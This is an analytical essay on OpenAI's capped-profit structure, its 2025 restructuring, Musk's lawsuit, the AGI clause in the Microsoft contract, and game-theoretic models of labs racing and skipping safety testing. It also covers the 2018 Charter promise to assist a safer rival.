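| Investors | Amount invested | Cap | Most they can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $100 million | 100 times | $10 billion |
| Second round | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
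| Later rounds | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion |
| Total | $11.1 billion | | $90 billion |

The nonprofit gets none of the first $90 billion and all of the rest. If the company pays out $9 billion a year, which would be an excellent result for most start-ups, the nonprofit waits ten years for its first dollar. A company at the one percent yardstick, with $1.2 trillion of profit a year, would pay off every investor in about four weeks. (If the nonprofit instead collected each investor's excess as soon as that investor reached the limit, some money would arrive earlier, but the general picture would be the same.)

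So the cap made almost no difference to how OpenAI would divide its profits unless the company earned a windfall, in which case the difference would be enormous.

The same multiple can be generous or strict, depending on when the investor bought. Suppose OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019 and an investor paid $30 million for 1 percent of it. A cap of 100 times the investment would be $3 billion. If the stake were never diluted, it would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, a level the company passed in 2025. At the late 2026 price of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $12.5 billion without a cap, more than four times the capped amount.

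In practice, a company that keeps raising money issues new shares, which dilute the old ones. If dilution had cut the investor's stake by three-quarters, to 0.25 percent, it would be worth about $3.1 billion at the 2026 price, just above the cap. With heavier dilution, the stake could still be below the cap. A limit that looked absurdly high in 2019 had therefore nearly been reached, or already been passed, seven years later, before OpenAI had made any profit.

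A cap of 100 times would have no practical effect on an investor who bought at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because the company would have to be worth $125 trillion, more than a year of world output, to reach it. Under a cap of five times, an investor who bought at $300 billion would reach the limit at $1.5 trillion, not counting dilution. A low cap could therefore reduce later investors' returns without OpenAI earning anything like a windfall.

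The cap was also the same however long investors waited for their return. A hundredfold return over ten years is 58 percent a year. Over thirty years it is 17 percent a year, which is still very good but much less attractive for backing a laboratory with no revenue. Early investors in the most successful technology companies have made more than a thousand times their money, so a venture fund could reasonably consider 100 times too low for a company that hoped to build AGI.

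This may be why OpenAI loosened the rule. The Economist and The Information reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI didn't announce the change itself. At that rate, it would double about every four years:

cap after n years = 100 × 1.2ⁿ

The $10 million stake could then earn up to $2.5 billion by 2030, $15 billion by 2040 and $95 billion by 2050. If the cap rose at the same rate for everybody in the invented example, the $90 billion total would grow to $8.6 trillion by 2050. Once the cap rises 20 percent a year, an investor who hasn't reached it will do so only if the stake's value grows faster than that, which few companies manage for long. Under those terms, the nonprofit still had a claim if OpenAI took over much of the economy, but it would probably have got nothing if OpenAI only became as profitable as Alphabet.

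### The five days in November 2023

The nonprofit was protected by its control of the company as well as by the profit cap. Its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, heard the news minutes before the public did.

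The investors had no legal means to reverse Altman's dismissal, but they could put strong pressure on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat on the new board.

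Many of those employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The cap on their returns didn't reduce what they stood to lose. If the company collapsed, someone whose stake had tripled under a tenfold cap would lose as much as an ordinary shareholder. A cap weakens the desire for more profit only when an owner is close to reaching it, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's owners were probably far from theirs.

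Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told the director Helen Toner that she had violated her duties by letting the company come so close to ruin. Toner reportedly replied that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. This was a fair answer under the 2019 rules, which made the mission her duty, but a director of a normal company could not have given it. The nonprofit had given its directors the legal freedom they needed, but they couldn't use it when nearly all of the staff opposed them.

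The staff had reasons besides money to revolt. Many liked Altman, and the board never gave them a convincing explanation. Altman said he held no equity. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the affair, concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. So nobody has yet seen what would happen if the nonprofit cost its investors billions by blocking the release of a dangerous model. The episode does show that a board's power over an AI lab depends on people who can leave, and that those people have more to lose from a fight as the company's valuation rises.

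### Why investors wanted the cap gone

After the crisis, investors asked for more in return for funding OpenAI. In two funding rounds, they reportedly obtained the right to take back a total of $26.6 billion if OpenAI didn't free itself from the nonprofit by certain dates. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had refused to invest because of how the nonprofit governed the company. But Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment did little to hinder fundraising, and that the real purpose of the change was to escape the duty to use AI for everyone's benefit.

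Zingales is right about the first-round limit, but the later limits matter more because most of the money came in under them. They were set at much lower multiples, and an investor who puts in billions has to care about a limit of a few times that investment.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and a public campaign by former employees and others, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It still went ahead with removing the cap, so that all the owners would hold ordinary stock. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but didn't in a world with "many great AGI companies".

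The same disagreement about competition divides optimists and sceptics over the price of AI. If Altman was right that there would be many strong competitors, the highest caps would never take effect, so investors would lose nothing by keeping them. Critics took the investors' insistence on removing the caps as a sign that they still believed enormous returns were possible.

That inference is plausible, but weaker than it looks. The later, lower caps could limit returns even at valuations that investors could justify without believing in transformative AI. Investors also dislike paying lawyers to work out how to divide returns when each owner has a different cap, and it is hard to imagine selling such stakes on a stock exchange. An investor who thought a windfall had only a one-in-twenty chance would still want the cap removed, even while expecting Altman's crowded market to be more likely.

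### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, got a stake worth $135 billion and new contract terms.

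The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within fifteen years. OpenAI didn't disclose how many. The Information reported that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were valued at $5 trillion.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. Under these conditions, the foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, most of whom must be independent, and it has a right to information about the company's models and research. Senior people must report regularly to the attorneys general, and the foundation must give them 21 days' notice before accepting any reduction in its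 governance rights.

The most important conditions concern safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board.

These powers are easier to enforce than a general promise, since the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. But in 2019 the duty to the mission came first in every decision the company made. Now it has absolute priority only on safety and security questions, and somebody has to decide which questions those are. Whether to release a model that fails a security test is clearly one, but it's less clear whether the category includes signing a computing contract so large that the company can't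 afford to delay its next model.

The foundation's power to replace the company's directors may matter less than it seems. At the time of the restructuring, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so using this power would mostly have meant dismissing themselves. Two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, pointed out that three of the supposedly independent directors ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its sales. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, still found the outcome better than he had expected. As directors of a charity, the people on both boards still have a legal duty to its mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

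### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

Critics mostly accept that the foundation is now very rich. They object that it had a claim to nearly all of OpenAI's profit in the most extreme outcomes and exchanged this for about a quarter. Mowshowitz called the exchange the greatest theft in human history. He thought control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company, excluding any profit above the caps. His estimate for control is hard to judge because the foundation kept the formal right to choose the directors. It either kept some control through that right or, if the right means little, had less control to sell.

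OpenAI's defenders can reply that the foundation's claim on everything above a distant and rising limit might never have paid anything. The foundation exchanged it for shares that have a price today and that benefit from profits starting with the first dollar. It soon committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI, which it could hardly have done with a claim that might start paying in 2045.

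OpenAI negotiated the caps in private, so their total is a guess. Suppose it was $500 billion in 2025. If all the caps then rose by 20 percent a year, the total would reach $7.7 trillion by 2040. The table compares the two claims by showing what the nonprofit would receive if OpenAI paid out a steady profit for twenty years. It leaves out the warrant and any dilution.

| Yearly profit paid out | Total over 20 years | Old claim, caps fixed at $500 billion | Old claim, caps raised to $7.7 trillion | New 26 percent stake |
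|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $400 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $200 billion | $4 trillion | $3.5 trillion | Nothing | $1.04 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | $24 trillion | $23.5 trillion | $16.3 trillion | $6.2 trillion |

The foundation's new stake is clearly better than its old claim at a modest profit, when the old claim pays nothing, but far worse at a windfall profit, even after the caps have risen fifteenfold. To match the old claim at a windfall profit, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's share of the company from 26 percent to about two-thirds, and no reporting suggests that it is nearly that large.

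The yearly profit of $200 billion in the middle row would beat Saudi Aramco's record but still be far from a windfall. At that level, the nonprofit lost more than two-thirds of its money in the exchange if the caps were fixed, but gained a trillion dollars if they were rising. Anyone judging the deal therefore needs to know whether the reported 20 percent rule applied to all the investors or only to those in the first round, and OpenAI hasn't published the contracts.

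In general, the old claim pays more when

total paid out > sum of the caps ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 × sum of the caps

Even a small chance of a windfall can make the old claim worth more than the shares. If the caps did rise and the only possible outcomes are the modest profit and the windfall, the old claim has the higher expected value when the chance of a windfall is above roughly 1 percent. If the middle outcome has a 50 percent chance, that threshold rises to a little under 6 percent. Someone who agrees with Altman's 2019 remarks should therefore conclude that the nonprofit gave away an immense amount of money, though the shares should look like the better choice to anyone who expects AI companies to earn as little as airlines have.

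Expected value is only one sensible way to compare them, though. A charity can do a great deal with its first $100 billion and probably much less with its sixteenth trillion. Also, only money that arrives before AGI could pay for work on making it safe. The old claim would have come due when OpenAI had become the most powerful company in history and investors, employees and several governments all wanted the same trillions, so a contract signed in 2019 might not have held up very well. OpenAI argued that it couldn't raise enough money with the cap in place. If so, the old claim would have been a large share of a company too poor to win.

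Still, those arguments mostly explain why the nonprofit should have wanted some shares, not why it had to give up its claim on extreme profits entirely. It could have asked for a smaller stake now plus most of the profit above some very high level, say $10 trillion in total. If investors expected many AGI companies and ordinary profits, they would have sold that right cheaply. The warrant is a small step in this direction. It gives the foundation more shares once OpenAI's value passes a threshold, but it leaves the other shareholders' returns unlimited.

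The foundation's stake, the more certain part of the exchange, also carries risk, because nearly all of its value is the price of shares in a company that loses money. The stake did very well in its first year. New share sales diluted it to about 22.5 percent, but at a valuation of $1.25 trillion it is worth $281 billion, more than double the original figure. If OpenAI fell back to its 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the foundation would lose about $170 billion.

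### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). As a donor, he never held a stake, capped or otherwise. He left the board in 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control of OpenAI or merge it into his car company, Tesla. He sued in 2024, when he also owned a rival lab, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

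Musk wanted the court to undo much of what OpenAI had built since 2019. He demanded hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. OpenAI had countersued, claiming he was trying to slow down a competitor.

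The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and ended on 18 May. The nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had wrongly enriched themselves.

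Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The verdict did leave his main accusation undecided, but his appeal is unlikely to succeed, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on questions of fact, such as when he learned of OpenAI's plans. Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. The law professor Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought a successful challenge unlikely, because time limits are usually a clear rule.

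*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that in late May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial, on his antitrust claims. The restructuring remains in force. The verdict also makes it harder for a donor to challenge such a restructuring. OpenAI moved away from a pure nonprofit in steps, starting with a public announcement in 2019, and the time limit on challenging an early step can run out long before anyone knows how much money is involved. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who had already reached an agreement with OpenAI.

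### A valuation of $1.25 trillion

With the cap gone and the trial won, OpenAI could sell shares much like any other company. In October 2026 it was negotiating to raise up to $30 billion from the investment firm Coatue and investors in the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the talks called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). OpenAI lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, and in early November Reuters reported that it had raised $11 billion at that valuation (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026).

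Under the ten-year assumptions Damodaran used for Anthropic, that price requires an eventual yearly profit of about $230 billion, or 0.2 percent of today's world output. This profit is close to the figure in the middle row of the table. In that row, the exchange was either very good or very bad for the nonprofit, depending on a clause OpenAI has never published.

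## The Microsoft contract that tied AGI to profits

The profit cap limited how much money investors could take out of OpenAI. A contract with Microsoft, the largest of them, also limited what technology it could take. Microsoft began investing in July 2019 and received a licence to use OpenAI's models in its products, but only "pre-AGI" ones. OpenAI's website stated that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", in a passage quoted in Elon Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon republished. (IP is intellectual property, such as the trained models and the code that runs them.)

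The 36-page contract became public at Musk's trial in 2026. It defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at "most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit board, on which Microsoft had no vote, could decide when a system met that description.

### Why the contract left out the most valuable product

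To license all of OpenAI's future technology, Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to agree on a price. If AGI proved to be worth a large part of the world economy, any sum Microsoft could pay in 2019 would look tiny by comparison. OpenAI had warned its first investors in its 2018 terms that nobody could easily predict "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Excluding AGI meant nobody had to price it, and it also suited a charity that didn't want such a technology to belong to one profit-driven company.

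Microsoft accepted the exclusion because it thought AGI was unlikely. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote in a 2018 email quoted by PC Gamer that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

Two parties who disagree this much can easily agree on a deal. Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to whoever held the licence, and that OpenAI saw a 10 percent chance of building it in time while Microsoft saw a 0.1 percent chance. Excluding AGI then lets OpenAI keep something it values at $100 billion, while Microsoft gives up something it values at $1 billion. The clause is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI took a windfall seriously in 2019, but we can infer little from it about what Microsoft expected.

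### The $100 billion definition

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the two companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's exclusive rights if it determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion at the time. The AI didn't need to have earned the money already, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether it could earn it.

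The public first heard of this in December 2024, when The Information reported that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. It cited documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, which put the total at about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes the key sentences in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

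The $100 billion was a total over any number of years, not a yearly profit, and the test was about the ability to earn it. Summaries soon blurred this. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described systems that had to both generate the returns and outperform people at most valuable work. The Information's 2025 reporting, which is more detailed and probably more accurate, instead describes the profit test as a separate and easier way to end Microsoft's exclusivity. Court evidence does at least support the $92 billion figure. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that it appeared in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023.

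The figure looks less arbitrary next to the profit cap. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, and $92 billion was roughly seven times that, which fits the single-digit caps Altman had described. In effect, OpenAI could end the exclusive arrangement once it could pay its earliest backers in full. This condition makes commercial sense but has little to do with how intelligent a machine is.

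It is also a small sum by the standards of a windfall.

| Company | Yearly profit | Time to earn $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet in 2025 | $132 billion | 9 months |
| Saudi Aramco in 2022, the record | $161 billion | 7.5 months |
| Nvidia at its latest quarterly pace | $261 billion | 4.6 months |
| A firm earning 1% of gross world product | $1.2 trillion | 1 month |

Spread over ten years, $100 billion is $10 billion a year, or less than a hundredth of the windfall threshold. OpenAI could have met the contract's definition of AGI while being less profitable than many ordinary companies.

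In 2024 OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. But the test was about the ability to earn profits, and OpenAI had arguably already passed it. In 2025 Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion, according to GeekWire. Even the lowest estimate implied more than $100 billion of future profit in total. Microsoft could have replied that most of this profit would come from models OpenAI hadn't built yet, and its right to approve the method would have given that reply some force.

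### What each company gained from the timing

Before any declaration of AGI, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Futurism reports that a finding of sufficient AGI would have ended the exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies. A declaration of full AGI would have cut Microsoft off from the new technology. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring early, and would gain more as its models improved. Microsoft would lose whatever OpenAI gained, so it wanted the declaration to come late or never.

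Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). It had some reason to worry, because OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring it when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, although programming is only a small part of "most economically valuable work". Microsoft wanted the clause removed and OpenAI refused, according to Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025).

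The two chief executives' views on AGI matched their companies' interests. Altman suggested it was near. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called talk of AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed testing for 10 percent annual growth in the world economy instead. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought growth that fast was unlikely in the United States even if AI progressed rapidly, so Nadella's test would almost certainly have left Microsoft's licence intact until it expired in 2030. Both men may well have been sincere, and Microsoft's executives had doubted AGI long before they had $13 billion at stake.

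OpenAI never declared AGI. Doing so would have started a dispute with Microsoft, which supplied much of its computing power and had to approve its restructuring. A funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, depended on completing that restructuring by the end of 2025. The clause was more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations with Microsoft than it would have been if invoked. Microsoft could also threaten to stall the talks and keep its existing rights.

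Neither test measured whether a model was dangerous, and a declaration would not have required OpenAI to delay releasing it. A model that could help someone build a weapon but had few paying customers would have stayed under Microsoft's licence. The original exclusion could have helped with safety indirectly, by leaving the nonprofit free to decide what to do with AGI without owing Microsoft a copy. But the directors would have had to decide whether to declare AGI while the company stood to gain commercially from a declaration.

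### Why profit is a poor test of ability

Suppose three labs each build a system that can do any office job. Competition pushes the price close to cost, so none of them can earn $100 billion, and by the profit test none has built AGI. Suppose another company has a program that only prepares tax returns, but rivals can't copy it, and it earns $5 billion a year. That program passes the test after twenty years, and Google's search advertising has already passed it many times over.

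Profit also depends on costs unrelated to the model's abilities. If Nvidia doubled the price of its chips, a system that had qualified as AGI might stop qualifying, even though it could do the same work as before.

The best argument for a profit test is that the original definition was even harder to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls it neither concrete nor easily observable. Someone would have to decide which people the system must outperform, how much each job is worth, and whether anyone can tell before companies have put the system to work. Accountants can at least add up profits. But OpenAI and Microsoft gave up most of that advantage when they chose the *ability* to earn profits, because somebody then has to forecast prices, costs and competition. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs made a similar forecast when they valued OpenAI,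 and Goldman's figure was twice the top of Morgan Stanley's range.

### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) announced the panel without saying who would sit on it, who would choose its members or what evidence they would use. OpenAI could no longer establish alone that it had reached AGI, but it could still delay that finding by not declaring AGI, because the panel could not act until it did.

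Microsoft received roughly 27 percent of OpenAI. The table shows how its main rights changed then and in the amendment of April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models | Through 2030, without AGI | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
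| OpenAI's revenue payments | Reportedly 20 percent | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total limit |

The October agreement removed the worst risk for Microsoft by letting it keep using OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It also let Microsoft itself pursue AGI, which the earlier contract had reportedly barred until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply, though Microsoft described them as far above what the leading models of the time needed.

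In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue payments. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, which it would otherwise have kept through 2030. At OpenAI's late 2026 revenue of about $50 billion a year, verification a year earlier would have saved OpenAI about $10 billion in payments, which were 20 percent of revenue. Microsoft owned 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would indirectly have recovered 27 cents of each dollar saved. It still had reason to prefer a late date, but a weaker one than before.

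OpenAI had meanwhile stopped thinking of AGI as a single event. In March 2025 it wrote in a post that the first AGI would be only one step in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The Decoder contrasts that post with the new contract. A panel would have had to pick a date on which this gradual process produced AGI, and billions of dollars would have depended on its choice.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that day that the October terms still stood, including the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it, but the terms lasted only two more months.

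### What remains after April 2026

The amendment of 27 April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company, though they normally launch first on Microsoft's. Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), up to a total limit that the announcement doesn't give. Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

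They are right about the payments and the licence to models, which now end on fixed dates or at a fixed sum. But the April announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's access to research methods or the limits on computing power, both of which the October agreement tied to AGI. If those terms survived, the panel could still cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research before the end of 2030, which would matter to a company building competing models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was doing that by June. The companies do not appear to have announced any further amendment by early December 2026.

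Prior (2026) reports in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Microsoft still earns a great deal from OpenAI, with $24.1 billion of revenue from their commercial arrangements in the year to June 2026. Most of this is presumably payment for cloud computing, since a 20 percent revenue share could explain the full amount only if OpenAI had taken in about $120 billion.

The limit agreed in April applies only to the revenue payments, and Microsoft's returns on its shares remain uncapped. If OpenAI's annual profit ever reached one percent of today's world output, a 27 percent stake would entitle Microsoft to $324 billion a year. In less than four months, Microsoft would pass the $92 billion that was once the most it could ever receive. If OpenAI built AGI in 2028, Microsoft could also use it through 2032, whereas the 2019 contract would have given it no right to use AGI.

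## Safety promises when the prize for winning is very large

OpenAI and Microsoft argued for years about who would own AGI, but declaring AGI would not have obliged either company to slow down if it turned out to be dangerous. Labs make promises about slowing down in their published safety commitments, which state the conditions under which they will test, secure, delay or withhold a model. Keeping these promises takes time, and a lab that expects an enormous reward for finishing first has a reason to resent any delay.

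### A race that a careless team can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The highest score wins:

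score = c − s

A more cautious lab develops AI more slowly. Once the race ends, only the winner's caution affects the outcome. If the winner's level of caution is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

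In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to overtake the others, but it also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects balance when

safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

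or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved versions in which each team knows its own capability, or everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
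| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real value of μ, so these percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another. A larger μ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less, which always lowers the risk. Less enmity also lowers it. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, but can lower it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

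Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, because a team that knows it is behind has good reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of just 0.2, because if it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions.

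There is no sum of money anywhere in these formulas, because Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success to 1. The size of the prize enters through enmity, which is how much a team loses when a rival wins, measured against how much it loses in a disaster:

enmity = (own win − rival's win) ÷ (own win − disaster)

Suppose a rival's win leaves a lab with nothing and a disaster costs it $500 billion. If the prize is $100 billion, enmity is 0.17, and five teams that know nothing about each other take complete precautions. If the prize is $1.2 trillion, enmity is 0.71 and the chance of disaster is 72 percent, rising to 78 percent at $4.5 trillion. A larger prize therefore raises the risk a great deal until the prize is a few times the cost of a disaster, and not much after that. Enmity would be lower for an owner with shares in several labs. It would also be lower for a lab that expected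 its rival to share the winnings, which is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds donated profits to this model.

### When it pays to skip the tests

To illustrate the same temptation, suppose two labs are competing. A lab that runs all its tests has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs it $500 billion. If it skips some tests, those chances rise to 60 percent and 3 percent.

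gain from skipping = 10% × prize

added expected cost = 2% × $500 billion = $10 billion

A lab profits from skipping promised safety work once the prize exceeds $100 billion. That is less than Alphabet earned in 2025, and about the sum that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once used to define AGI. With a prize of $1.2 trillion, skipping the work gains the lab $120 billion and adds $10 billion of risk.

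Its rival can make the same calculation. The table shows what the first lab can expect if the prize is $200 billion and each lab pays only for its own disasters.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | $95 billion | $75 billion |
| Lab skips | $105 billion | $85 billion |

Each lab is $10 billion better off if it skips, whatever its rival does. So both skip, and each ends up with $85 billion instead of the $95 billion it would have had if neither had skipped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the real labs.

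The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If a disaster would cost the rest of the world $20 trillion, the two extra percentage points of risk add $400 billion of expected harm, which neither lab has a financial reason to consider. The world gets very little in return, because the 10-point increase in one lab's chance of winning mostly comes out of the other lab's chance.

A shortcut that raised the chance of disaster from 1 to 30 percent would be less tempting, because it would be profitable only if the prize exceeded $1.45 trillion. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a related result in 2026, using a model of two firms that advance at their own pace but face the same hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their findings that low risk can keep the firms racing forever, that high risk rules this out, and that hidden capabilities make a slower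 pace harder to sustain.

That last finding seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance is safest. The difference probably comes from what the teams can do with the information. In the older model, they choose their level of safety once and can't make a deal, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them more to cut safety. In the newer model, firms meet repeatedly and can reward each other's restraint, but only if they can observe it. For labs trying to agree on a slowdown, the newer model seems the better guide.

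*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also reacted to what their opponent had done in the previous round, so one unsafe choice could set off another. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain this behaviour. The game was idealised and nobody could cause a real disaster, but the results suggest that a lab in second or third place will feel the most pressure to develop AI unsafely.

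### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusually strong promise against racing. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the race model, this amounts to setting enmity near zero toward one kind of rival when the race is most dangerous.

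OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would have judged for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough and close enough to succeeding. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because the company thought advocacy alone would achieve too little. Even so, OpenAI treated the promise as a serious part of its design. In a later post about planning for AGI, it presented the promise and the profit cap as protections against the temptation to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

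Neither protection has lasted. OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles without the promise to assist another project, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer one. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring.

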